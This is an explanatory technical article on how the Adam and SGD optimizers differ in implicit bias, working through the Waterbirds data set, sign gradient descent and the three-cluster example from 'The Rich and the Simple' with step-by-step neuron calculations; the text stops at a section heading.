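# Adam versus SGD: Simplicity Bias and the Features Neural Networks Learn

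## The two optimizers and what "simple" and "rich" mean

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training to reduce its error on the training data. Two widely used optimizers are stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. SGD changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, while Adam rescales the change to each weight separately. Practitioners usually train language models with Adam and have long favoured SGD for images. Most comparisons of the two concern speed or average accuracy, but the choice may also affect which properties of the data a network relies on.

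Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images belong to the rarest combination, a waterbird on land. Two networks can fit all these images and reach the same training loss (the number that training reduces) even if one relies on the bird and the other relies on the background and memorises the exceptions.

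The bird is the core feature, which determines the label in training and after deployment. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If the mix of birds and backgrounds changes between training and use, the network faces a distribution shift. Average accuracy on images with the old mix hides the problem, so Sagawa and colleagues sorted the images into four groups, by bird and background, and also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four. Their standard network correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of test images, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group.

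Such different solutions can coexist because modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable weights than the training data can determine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has a whole family of exact solutions. In the paper's experiments on images, text and medical records, networks with equal accuracy on ordinary test data behaved differently on stress tests, even when only the random seed differed. The starting weights and the update rule help determine which solution training returns. Researchers call an optimizer's systematic tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others its implicit bias, because the loss contains no term for it.

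In the NeurIPS paper *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that gradient descent tends towards a simple solution, while Adam learns several features. In their main example, gradient descent tends towards a straight line between the classes, while Adam learns a bent line closer to the best possible one. They also report that networks trained with Adam do better on a range of data sets with spurious features. They are "not advocating for one to always be better", because a preference for simple features can help on test data that resemble the training data and hurt under some distribution shifts.

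### The update rules

Both optimizers start from the gradient g, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent (GD) steps against it:

w ← w − η g

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. GD in the strict sense computes g from all the training examples. SGD uses the same formula but estimates g from a small random batch. Many proofs use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

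Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, set out step number t as follows, with every operation applying to each weight on its own:

1. Update the average of the gradient: m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g.
2. Update the average of its square: v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g².
3. Correct for the fact that both averages started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).
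4. Move the weight: w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Adam's default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The two betas set how many recent steps the averages mainly reflect, roughly ten for the gradient and a thousand for its square, and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing m̂ by √v̂ in the last line makes the step independent of the gradient's scale. If every gradient grows a hundredfold, m̂ and √v̂ both grow a hundredfold, so their ratio doesn't change.

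Sign gradient descent (signGD) discards the size of each gradient entry altogether and keeps only its sign:

w ← w − η sign(g)

Adam with β₁, β₂ and ε all at zero is exactly this rule. Whatever the betas, Adam's first step is also a sign step (leaving out the tiny ε):

m̂ = (1 − β₁) g / (1 − β₁) = g, and v̂ = (1 − β₂) g² / (1 − β₂) = g²

m̂ / √v̂ = g / |g| = sign(g)

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (1, 0.01), and the learning rate is 0.1. GD changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.001), so it moves almost entirely along the first weight, while signGD changes both weights by −0.1. Raising the learning rate does not correct this imbalance in GD, because it scales both changes by the same factor.

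The difference can last to the end of training. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero, and is trained with squared error on a single example with inputs (1, 0.01) and target −1. The first gradient is then the one above. With small steps, GD ends near (−1, −0.01) and signGD near (−0.99, −0.99). Both fit the example perfectly, but on a new input of (0, 1) the GD model predicts about −0.01 and the signGD model about −0.99. The training data doesn't show which prediction is right. The larger weight signGD puts on the second input is useful if that input is a weak trace of the core feature, but it magnifies an accident of the sample if the input is only that.

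Adam is somewhat better protected than signGD against magnifying noise. If the small entry flips between +0.01 and −0.01 at every step, signGD keeps moving that weight back and forth at full size. In Adam, the flips largely cancel in the average of the gradients but not in the average of their squares, so at the default β₁ the step settles at about a twentieth of the learning rate. More generally, *Dissecting Adam* (2017) separates each weight's update into a direction, given by the sign of the gradient, and a distance, given by an estimate of the gradient's relative variance. A small entry therefore gets nearly a full step when its sign is steady, but a smaller one when its sign is erratic.

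The two rules are points on a continuum. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the square root in Adam's denominator with an adjustable exponent p, so that p = 0 gives SGD with momentum (which uses a running average of the gradient) and p = ½ gives an Adam-like update. In the two-weight example, p = ¼ would produce a first step in the ratio 1 to 0.1. They then compared runs at equal training loss instead of equal training time. Most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared in this comparison, but p still changed how the update was divided among the weights. This is good evidence that Adam does more than follow the same path as SGD at a higher speed, although it does not by itself show that the resulting features are better. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, a larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest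 ones.

Much of the theory uses signGD as a stand-in for Adam because signGD is far easier to analyse. How well it represents Adam is debatable. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that Adam performed about as well when its variance-based factors were shuffled at random among the weights, which suggests that most of Adam's benefit comes from the sign. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) compared the methods on language models with 160 million parameters, after extensive tuning of each method. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 53.62 for SGD, 36.78 for signGD on small batches, 23.23 for signGD with momentum and 21.86 for Adam. SignGD with momentum thus closes 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam needs only three quarters of the training budget to match it. These figures concern how fast a model learns, and models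 trained to similar perplexity with different optimizers could still learn different features.

### Networks, boundaries and margins

The theory in *The Rich and the Simple* concerns a small network with two layers:

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ max(0, wₘ·x)

Each of the m terms is a neuron whose weight vector wⱼ points in some direction in input space. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, makes the neuron's output zero for any input on the side that wⱼ points away from. The outer weights aⱼ are +1 or −1 and stay fixed, so training changes only the directions and lengths of the vectors wⱼ. The predicted class is the sign of f(x).

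The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the prediction switches from one class to the other, which here means f(x) = 0. A ReLU network's boundary can have many straight pieces, but it can also be linear. For example, two neurons that point in opposite directions along the first input, with outer weights +1 and −1, add up to max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁), which equals x₁, so the network is a linear classifier.

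For a known data distribution, the Bayes-optimal predictor picks the more probable label at every input. It still makes mistakes where the classes overlap, but no other classifier makes fewer on average. Vasudeva and colleagues use it as the reference when they call one boundary better than another.

The margin usually means the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary. The larger the margin, the larger the disturbance needed to change a prediction. Theorists of implicit bias use a related quantity. They rescale the weights to a fixed size and measure how confidently the network classifies its least certain training example. The result depends on how they measure size. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, so the weights (1, 1) are larger than (1, 0). The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest entry, so the two are equally large even though (1, 1) also uses the second weight.

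Earlier proofs, summarized in *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026), show that GD favours solutions with a large ℓ₂ margin and signGD those with a large ℓ∞ margin. This fits the two-weight example, but it does not determine which features a network learns. The proofs describe the very late stage of training, on data that the network can separate perfectly, and they identify candidates for the largest margin, of which there may be several. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that in a separable version of their clustered data, the straight and bent boundaries are both candidates under both norms. We therefore cannot use margin theory to distinguish the two optimizers there, and have to follow the neurons through training instead.

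Earlier work found that Adam shares signGD's preference for the ℓ∞ margin when the learning rate decays fast enough. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam no longer shares this preference when the learning rate is constant and the network has more than two layers. Adam's averages of squared gradients settle into fixed proportions that depend on the course of the run, after which each weight in effect has its own constant multiplier. In deep linear networks, no margin of the usual kind then describes where Adam ends up, and the starting weights influence the result. The theorem does not apply to the two-layer networks above, but for deeper networks it is a reason not to assume that what holds for signGD also holds for Adam at the end of a long run.

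### Two meanings of "simplicity bias"

The term simplicity bias covers two different findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

In one usage, "simplicity bias" means that the trained network relies on simple features even though more complex ones also predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses the term this way and ranks features by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to exploit them. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines this bias for networks with a single hidden layer.

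In the other usage it describes the order of learning. The network picks up simple features first and complex ones later, a pattern called stepwise learning here. The classic evidence comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, a paper often cited under the name of its co-author Dimitris Kalimeris. They trained networks with plain SGD on two-way tasks, such as telling animals from objects, and compared each network during training with a linear classifier. Their measure starts from the information that the network's prediction F carries about the label Y, and subtracts whatever F still adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction L:

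μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

If μ is close to I(F; Y), the linear classifier accounts for nearly all of the network's success. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in the early phase of training, up to the point where the network performed as well as the linear classifier. In one task, which divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into two sets of five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success at that point, compared with 31% for a random classifier that was equally informative about the label. The network then learned nonlinear structure while μ stayed level, so it kept its early knowledge. The result concerns agreement between predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the network's boundary may be very complicated even while a linear classifier explains its performance.

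A later theory paper, *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), explains how SGD learns certain functions in steps. In its account, SGD moves from one saddle to the next. Saddles are regions where the loss is nearly flat, and progress stalls there until the network finds the next component of the function.

Stepwise learning does not always produce a simple model, since a network that starts with a straight-line rule may add the curve later. But when the first feature already classifies almost every training example correctly, little error remains to drive further learning, and training may stop before the second feature has any influence. This also helps explain the tendency's mixed reputation. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) recounts that many researchers welcomed it as a form of Occam's razor that helps networks generalize, until Shah and colleagues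 linked it to reliance on spurious correlations.

"Rich" also has two meanings. In comparisons of Adam and SGD, rich features are a set of learned features that covers several predictive directions in the data. In deep-learning theory, the "rich regime" is training in which the weights move far enough to form new features, as opposed to "lazy" training, in which they barely leave their starting values. The two meanings are independent. For example, gradient descent from small starting weights can be firmly in the rich regime, turning every neuron far from its initial direction, and still leave all the neurons pointing along a single line.

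## Why gradient descent learns a straight boundary on clustered data

Vasudeva and colleagues use data with only three clusters of points, so we can calculate by hand how gradient descent moves a single neuron. The calculation shows why all the neurons end up on one line.

### The three clusters

Each example is a point (x₁, x₂) with a label of +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally common. The negative examples form one cluster, centred on the horizontal axis to the left of the origin. The positive examples form two clusters of equal size to the right, one above the axis and one below it:

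- negative centre: (−μ₃, 0)
- upper positive centre: (μ₁, μ)
- lower positive centre: (μ₁, −μ)

The points scatter around each centre in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) pattern with standard deviation σ in both directions. Vasudeva and colleagues adapted the design from the "slabs" data of Shah and colleagues, replacing the slabs with Gaussian clusters.

The horizontal coordinate x₁ is the simple feature, because a single threshold on it separates most positive examples from most negative ones. The vertical coordinate x₂ also carries information about the label, but a classifier needs two thresholds to use it, because positive examples have a large or very negative x₂ and negative examples lie in between.

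The height μ and a shape parameter ω fix the horizontal positions:

μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω)

μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω)

For μ = 0.3 and ω = 2, this gives μ₁ = 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 and μ₃ = 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375. The positive centres are (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the negative centre is (−0.375, 0). The two formulas are chosen to put all three centres at the same distance from the origin, here 0.375. The network has no bias terms (constants added inside the neurons), so its output at the origin is always zero and its boundary has to pass through the origin. Equal distances make the best possible boundary pass through the origin too.

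That best boundary is bent. When the clusters are tight, the Bayes-optimal predictor comes close to choosing the label of the nearest centre. Above the axis the nearest positive centre is the upper one, and the points equally far from it and from the negative centre lie on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 0. Below the axis the lower positive centre takes over, and the line becomes 2x₁ − x₂ = 0. The two lines meet at the origin and form a wedge around the negative cluster, with its tip pointing right. The exact formula for equal spread, after some simplification, is

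x₁ = −(σ² / ωμ) · log cosh(μx₂ / σ²)

The function log cosh is flat near zero and almost straight away from it, so the exact boundary is the same wedge with a rounded tip. The parameter ω sets the slope of the wedge's arms. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, study the same task and give the slopes as ±ω, which is correct when x₁ is the horizontal axis. Vasudeva and colleagues give ±1/ω, which is the horizontal change per unit of height.

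A vertical boundary at x₁ = 0 misclassifies some points that the wedge gets right. For example, the point (−0.1, 0.3) is 0.33 from the upper positive centre and 0.41 from the negative one, so positive is the better guess, but the vertical line labels it negative. With σ = 0.1, the vertical line misclassifies about 0.62% of examples and the Bayes-optimal predictor about 0.06%. Most of this gap comes from the missing bias terms, since a vertical line at x₁ = −0.075, halfway between the classes, would misclassify only about 0.13%. The task is therefore better suited to showing which features each optimizer learns than how much accuracy depends on them.

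### The forces on one neuron

The theory uses a linear loss, −y f(x), averaged over the whole distribution. With this loss, every example keeps the same influence throughout training, whether or not the network already classifies it correctly. The neurons also do not affect one another, so we can study each one alone.

Take a neuron with weight vector w and outer weight a. An example x with label y adds a·y·x to the neuron's descent direction if it activates the neuron (w·x ≥ 0), and adds nothing otherwise. If a = +1, active positive examples pull w towards themselves and active negative examples push it away. Vasudeva and colleagues average these contributions over the three clusters in their Proposition 2. Written in terms of the cluster centres c₊ (upper positive), c₋ (lower positive) and c₀ (negative), the result is

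descent direction = (a/4) · [ p₊c₊ + p₋c₋ − 2p₀c₀ + σ(φ₊ + φ₋ − 2φ₀)u ]

Here u is the neuron's direction, w divided by its length. The share of the upper cluster that activates the neuron is p₊ = Φ(c₊·u/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The height of the normal curve at c₊·u/σ is φ₊. The other p's and φ's are defined the same way for the other clusters.

For a neuron with a = +1, the terms work as follows:

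- p₊c₊ pulls the neuron right and up, towards the upper positive cluster.
- p₋c₋ pulls it right and down, towards the lower positive cluster.
- −2p₀c₀ pushes it right, away from the negative cluster. The factor of 2 appears because this cluster holds twice as many examples as either positive one.
- The term with u corrects for the fact that the neuron responds only to part of each cluster, and that part lies further along u than the centre does. It makes the neuron longer or shorter but cannot turn it.

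Leaving out the correction and the common factor, the two coordinates of the descent direction are

horizontal: μ₁(p₊ + p₋) + 2μ₃p₀

vertical: μ(p₊ − p₋)

The two positive clusters' contributions to a neuron's gradient add horizontally and oppose each other vertically. If the neuron responds equally to both clusters, the vertical contributions cancel, even though a point's height helps predict its label. Height is useful only as distance from the axis, in either direction, and averaging over both clusters removes that information.

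### One step, worked through

Consider a neuron with a = +1 that points up and to the right at 45 degrees, so u = (0.707, 0.707), and let σ = 0.1. Almost the whole upper cluster activates it, along with 29.8% of the lower cluster and 0.4% of the negative one. The terms are:

- upper positive cluster: 0.9999 × (0.225, 0.3) = (0.2250, 0.3000)
- lower positive cluster: 0.298 × (0.225, −0.3) = (0.0670, −0.0894)
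- negative cluster: −2 × 0.004 × (−0.375, 0) = (0.0030, 0)
- correction: 0.0323 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0.0229, 0.0229)

They add up to about (0.318, 0.233), which points 36.3 degrees above the horizontal. The factor of ¼ shortens the step but does not change its direction. The neuron points at 45 degrees, so the step turns it towards the horizontal axis. A small step turns it only slightly, but if the starting weights are tiny compared with the step, the neuron points close to 36.3 degrees straight away.

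The turn strengthens its own cause. At a lower angle the neuron responds to more of the lower cluster, which cancels more of the upward pull. The same calculation at smaller angles gives:

| Neuron's angle | Share of lower cluster that activates it | Descent direction | Angle of that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 30% | (0.318, 0.233) | 36.3° |
| 36° | 52% | (0.375, 0.166) | 23.9° |
| 24° | 80% | (0.430, 0.072) | 9.5° |
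| 9.5° | 96% | (0.450, 0.013) | 1.7° |

Starting at a steeper angle does not help the neuron keep its vertical component. If it points straight up, it barely responds to the lower cluster, but half of the negative cluster activates it and pushes it strongly to the right. The descent direction is about (0.60, 0.22), or 20 degrees above the horizontal. If a = −1, all the signs flip, and the neuron ends up pointing left.

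Under gradient descent, the neuron turns because the update keeps the proportions of the gradient, whose horizontal component is larger. SignGD would replace (0.318, 0.233) with (1, 1) and leave the neuron at 45 degrees.

### Every neuron ends up on the axis

Vasudeva and colleagues generalize this calculation in their Theorem 1. They state that under gradient flow with ω ≥ 2 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8, every neuron with a = +1 ends up pointing along (1, 0) and every neuron with a = −1 along (−1, 0), regardless of its initial direction. The result holds for a network of any width, so it does not rely on overparameterization.

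The proof tracks the cosine of the angle θ between the neuron and the positive horizontal axis. The cosine is 1 when a neuron lies on the axis and points right. Its rate of change is

a · d(cos θ)/dt = (sin²θ / 4‖w‖) · [ μ₁(p₊ + p₋) + 2μ₃p₀ − μ(p₊ − p₋) cot θ ]

where ‖w‖ is the neuron's length. The bracket contains the horizontal pull minus the vertical pull times cot θ. It is positive exactly when the pull points at a lower angle than the neuron does, which is the comparison in the table. At 45 degrees, for instance, the bracket is about 0.295 − 0.211 = 0.084. If it stays positive, the cosine keeps growing for neurons with a = +1 and keeps shrinking for those with a = −1.

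The proof shows that the growing cosine approaches 1, so the angle shrinks to zero. A neuron turns more slowly as it gets longer, but its length grows at most in proportion to time t because the gradient has a limited size. If the cosine stayed below some value under 1 forever, it would have to grow at a rate of at least a constant divided by 1 + t. That growth would add up to at least a multiple of log(1 + t), which is impossible because log(1 + t) has no upper limit and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

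Once all the neurons lie on the axis, x₂ has no effect on the output, as in the earlier example of two opposite neurons. If A is the combined length of the neurons that point right and B that of the neurons that point left, the network computes

f(x) = A max(0, x₁) − B max(0, −x₁)

This has the same sign as x₁, so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0 even if A and B differ. In the worked example, the left-pointing neurons grow about 1.7 times as fast as the right-pointing ones, so f has a different slope on each side of the line. This puts a kink in f, but the boundary does not move and the classifier is still linear.

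Under the linear loss, every example contributes to the gradient at full strength throughout training, so learning does not stop for lack of remaining error, as it can in stepwise learning. The network ignores x₂ because the updates towards the two positive clusters cancel in that direction, and longer training makes the cancellation more complete.

Vasudeva and colleagues also simulated the process with the values above (μ = 0.3, ω = 2, σ = 0.1). They trained 100 neurons from small starting weights for 20,000 steps, using the exact gradient from Proposition 2. With gradient descent, the neurons lined up along the two horizontal directions and the boundary was straight.

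### Very tight clusters are an exception

Theorem 1 does not hold over the whole range that Vasudeva and colleagues state. To prove that the bracket is positive, they need an upper bound on the normal density at some point between −λ and λ, where λ = μ₃/σ. They use the density at λ, but this is a lower bound, because the density is lowest at the ends of that interval.

The worked example still holds despite this error, because with μ/σ = 3 the bracket is positive at every angle. But for ω = 2 it turns negative at some angles once μ/σ exceeds about 5.5. If σ is 0.03 instead of 0.1, then μ/σ = 10, and only about 4% of the lower cluster activates a neuron at 45 degrees, too little to cancel much of the upward pull. The descent direction is then 51 degrees, so the neuron turns away from the axis, towards the upper cluster. The argument for a straight boundary therefore depends on the noise making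 the clusters wide enough that a neuron pointing at one is also activated by part of the other.

Another theorem in the same paper, for clusters that have shrunk to single points, is consistent with this. In that setting, gradient descent leaves some neurons pointing directly at the positive clusters. For ω = 2 and a very wide network, the formulas imply that about 7% of neurons point at each of the two clusters. These neurons bend the boundary so that each arm leans about 3 degrees away from the vertical, compared with 27 degrees for the Bayes-optimal wedge. Gradient descent still learns a much straighter boundary than the Bayes-optimal one, so the error in the proof affects the claim of exact linearity more than the general tendency toward a straight boundary.

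### Which assumptions matter

The theorem depends on several simplifications, and Vasudeva and colleagues drop many of them in their experiments:

| Assumption in the theorem | Dropped in their experiments on this task? |
|---|---|
| Infinite data | Yes: 5,000 or 30,000 examples |
| Linear loss | Yes: cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification |
| Two dimensions | Yes: up to 100 |
| Equal spread in both directions | Yes: 0.2 horizontally and 0.15 vertically |
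| Infinitely small steps | Yes: learning rate 0.1, and batches of 50 in one run |
| Fixed outer weights | No |
| No bias terms | No |
| ω ≥ 2 and μ/σ ≥ 0.8 | No |

In the main run of this kind, with 5,000 examples, 1,000 neurons and cross-entropy loss, gradient descent again produced a straight boundary. The tests in higher dimensions are less demanding than the number of dimensions suggests. In the run with 100 dimensions, the 98 additional coordinates contained only faint noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so they gave the network no further features to learn.

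Replacing the linear loss with cross-entropy is the most informative change. Under cross-entropy, an example loses influence as the network becomes more confident about it, so the examples that the straight boundary gets wrong matter more over time. Most of them belong to the positive clusters and lie just left of the line, where a bent boundary would classify many of them correctly. They could in principle pull some neurons off the axis late in training. The experiments suggest that this does not happen much within ordinary training times, but the theorem does not rule it out for longer runs.

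In a different setup, DePavia and colleagues trained 200 neurons on 10,000 examples with ω ≈ 4.8 and μ/σ = 1.15, so the clusters overlapped far more in height. Gradient descent again learned a straight boundary. The researchers also trained a version with bias terms and adjustable outer weights on slightly rotated data, but they report its results only for Adam and signGD, so those results don't show how the additions affect gradient descent.

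Earlier work by Lyu, Li and colleagues, *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), partly fills this gap. They analysed gradient flow on two-layer networks in which both layers learn, using logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), a finite data set and leaky ReLU neurons, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. They assumed that a straight line can separate the classes and that the data are symmetric, meaning that for every example x the set also contains −x with the opposite label. When the starting weights are small, the neurons line up along two directions early in training and are still aligned when training converges. The final classifier is linear and has the largest possible margin.

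This good outcome depends on the symmetry. Lyu and colleagues also proved that adding three points to any linearly separable data set can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest possible. In one asymmetric example, a bent boundary has a much larger margin than the straight one, yet their theory suggests that gradient flow still converges to the straight one. Their theorems do not apply directly to the Gaussian clusters, which overlap and so have no perfect separator. But the theorems show that neurons can line up and produce a straight boundary even when the outer weights are free to change and the loss is one that practitioners use.

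## Why sign-based updates and Adam learn a bent boundary

In the worked example (μ = 0.3, ω = 2, σ = 0.1), gradient descent rotates a 45-degree neuron towards the horizontal axis, while signGD moves it by η(1, 1), which leaves its direction unchanged.

### A weak signal gets a full step

The contrast is larger for neurons close to the axis. At 9.5 degrees the descent direction was (0.450, 0.013). The vertical component is about 34 times smaller than the horizontal one, so gradient descent barely moves the neuron vertically. SignGD again takes a step of η(1, 1), which moves the neuron up and away from the axis.

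This works because the vertical component is consistent, though weak. Take a neuron with outer weight a = +1. If it points above the axis, it responds to slightly more of the upper positive cluster than of the lower one, so the two vertical pulls don't fully cancel and the remainder points up. If it points below the axis, the remainder points down. SignGD discards the remainder's size, so each neuron moves further towards the side where it started.

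Vasudeva and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2, for signGD with the exact gradient and the linear loss. The final direction of a neuron depends on its outer weight a and its starting direction:

- a = +1, starting above the axis: (1, 1)
- a = +1, starting below the axis: (1, −1)
- a = +1, starting exactly on the axis: (1, 0)
- a = −1, starting anywhere: (−1, 0)

Neurons with a = −1 end up almost on the axis because all the signs in their gradient flip. Such a neuron moves left at every step, but its vertical step always points back towards the axis. Suppose η = 0.1 and the neuron starts at (0.02, 0.03). The first step takes it to (−0.08, −0.07), below the axis, so the next vertical step points up and the neuron moves to (−0.18, 0.03). The vertical steps keep cancelling in pairs while the horizontal steps add up, so after 100 steps the neuron is at (−9.98, 0.03), less than 0.2 degrees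 from the axis.

The theorem assumes that every neuron starts with a length below η/2, so that the first step determines which way it points. It also assumes that the spread is equal in both directions, that ω ≥ 2, and that μ/σ is between 0.8 and 1.5. The worked example has μ/σ = 3, which is outside this range, but the conclusion still holds there because both components of the exact gradient have the required sign at every angle. The upper limit of 1.5 comes from a loose bound in the proof.

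### How good the bent boundary is

We can now work out the boundary. In a very wide network with random starting directions, a quarter of the neurons end up along (1, 1), a quarter along (1, −1) and half along (−1, 0). Up to a constant factor, the network computes

f(x) = ¼ max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ¼ max(0, x₁ − x₂) − ½ max(0, −x₁)

To the left of the vertical axis and well above the horizontal axis, only the first and last terms are active, and they sum to (3x₁ + x₂)/4. The upper arm of the boundary is therefore the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the lower arm is its mirror image. The predicted label is the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|.

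Each arm leans 18 degrees away from the vertical, compared with 27 degrees for the Bayes-optimal arms when ω = 2. The factor of 3 comes from the step directions and the number of neurons along each one, so SignGD doesn't fit the angle of the bend to the data here, and the lean stays at 18 degrees whatever the value of ω.

In the worked example, the bent rule misclassifies about 0.07% of examples, close to the Bayes-optimal rate. The line x₁ = 0 misclassifies 0.55 percentage points more, the same gap that Vasudeva and colleagues measured between Adam and gradient descent when they simulated this example. The best vertical line, which a network without bias terms cannot learn, misclassifies only about 0.06 points more than the bent rule.

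Theorem 3 in the same paper compares the two rules more generally. It states that sign(3x₁ + |x₂|) has a strictly lower error than sign(x₁) under three conditions, where σₓ and σᵧ are the horizontal and vertical spreads and κ = σₓ²/σᵧ²:

- ω lies between 2 and 12
- κ lies between 1/ω² and 1, so the clusters are at least as wide vertically as horizontally
- μ/σᵧ ≥ 0.8 √κ ω

With equal spread, the last condition requires μ/σ to be at least 1.6, while Theorem 2 requires it to be at most 1.5. So no data set with equal spread meets the stated conditions of both theorems, although both conclusions hold for the worked example.

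The range of ω in Theorem 3 is also too wide. For the negative cluster, the proof divides by √κ where it should divide by √(9κ + 1), because the bent rule depends on the noise in both coordinates. The proof therefore understates the bent rule's error. With equal spread and the smallest μ/σ that the theorem allows, the bent rule is slightly worse than the straight one once ω exceeds about 6, because the best boundary is then nearly vertical and the bent rule's 18-degree lean is too large. The error rates are below 10⁻⁴⁰, so this reversal doesn't matter in practice for this task, but it shows that a more complex boundary is better only for some data distributions.

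### The measured gaps are small

Vasudeva and colleagues also measured how much accuracy Adam gains when they relax the theory's assumptions. They trained with full-batch Adam and gradient descent, set β₁ = β₂ = 0.9999, and used cross-entropy loss in the runs with finite data. All runs used ω = 2.

| Setting | Adam's lead in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 dimensions, 5,000 examples, μ = 0.3 | 0.32 |
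| Same, with μ = 0.25 | 0.595 |
| 20 dimensions, μ = 0.25 | 0.203 |
| 100 dimensions, 5,000 examples, μ = 0.2 | 0.618 |
| 100 dimensions, 30,000 examples, μ = 0.25 | 0.521 |
| 2 dimensions, exact gradient, μ = 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 10 dimensions, exact gradient, μ = 0.3 | 0.292 |

These gaps are small, and each is a single number without an error bar. Adam leads in all seven settings, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between settings are hard to interpret. For example, the gap at μ = 0.25 is much smaller in 20 dimensions than in 2 or 100.

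The task leaves little room for a larger difference in accuracy. In the first setting, a vertical line misclassifies about 0.6% of examples and the Bayes-optimal predictor about 0.3%, so no classifier could beat the line by much more than Adam did. Adam removed about half of the errors, which were already rare. Theorem 3 does not cover this setting, because the clusters are wider horizontally than vertically (κ is about 1.78). The experiments support the claim that the two optimizers learn different boundaries more strongly than the claim that this difference matters for accuracy.

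### What momentum changes

Vasudeva and colleagues analyse Adam's running averages in the earlier case where each cluster is a single point (σ = 0), with an infinitely wide network. Each neuron then responds to all of a cluster or none of it, so they can follow the neuron's whole path.

For ω = 2, a neuron within 36.9 degrees of the right-hand axis responds to both positive points, and their vertical pulls cancel exactly. The share of all directions that lie in this sector is

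p = (1/π) arctan((ω² − 1) / 2ω) ≈ 0.205

Theorem 4 gives the final share of neurons in each direction in terms of p. With ω = 2 the shares are:

| Final direction | Angle from the right-hand axis | GD | SignGD | Adam, betas near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 35.2% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| (−1, 0) | 180° | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| (0.6, ±0.8), straight at a positive cluster | ±53° | 14.8% | 0 | 0 |
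| (1, ±1) | ±45° | 0 | 29.5% | 14.8% |
| (s, ±1), with s from 0.72 to 1 | ±45° to ±54° | 0 | 0 | 14.8% |

Gradient descent does not learn a fully linear boundary here either, but signGD and Adam keep twice as many neurons off the axis. The difference comes from neurons with a = +1 that start out pointing up and to the left, between 90 and 143 degrees. Such a neuron responds to the upper positive point and the negative point, and both push it to the right. Its first gradient-descent step points at only 17 degrees, which puts the neuron in the sector where the vertical pulls cancel, and it ends up on the axis. The first signGD step points at 45 degrees, outside that sector, so the neuron responds only to the upper point and stays on the diagonal.

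This is also why the theorem requires ω to be below about 2.41. For larger values, the sector extends past 45 degrees, and the signGD step would land inside it too. The lower limit, about 1.47, ensures that the first gradient-descent step in the example above lands inside the sector.

With the shares in the table, the arms of the signGD boundary lean about 13 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for gradient descent. SignGD reaches 18 degrees when the clusters have some spread. With point clusters, the gradient's vertical component inside the sector is exactly zero, so signGD takes no vertical step there. Any spread makes that component tiny but nonzero, and signGD turns it into a full step. In practice, Adam's constant ε limits this effect, because a gradient entry far below 10⁻⁸ produces almost no movement.

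Momentum adds the directions (s, ±1), which belong to the same neurons that start out pointing up and to the left. Their first horizontal gradient is more than four times as large as the later ones, and Adam's average of squared gradients still includes it in later steps. For a while this makes the horizontal steps slightly too small, so the neurons point a little more steeply than 45 degrees. Vasudeva and colleagues show only that s lies between 0.72 and 1, but in their formula the influence of the first gradient fades as training continues, and s tends to 1. Adam with betas near 1 therefore eventually reaches the same directions as signGD in this setting.

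No theorem in the paper covers momentum when the clusters have some spread. The evidence for that case comes from the simulation described earlier, in which Adam ran with both betas set to 0.9999. The network's neurons converged to (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), the directions that Theorem 2 gives for signGD.

### Why margin theory allows both boundaries

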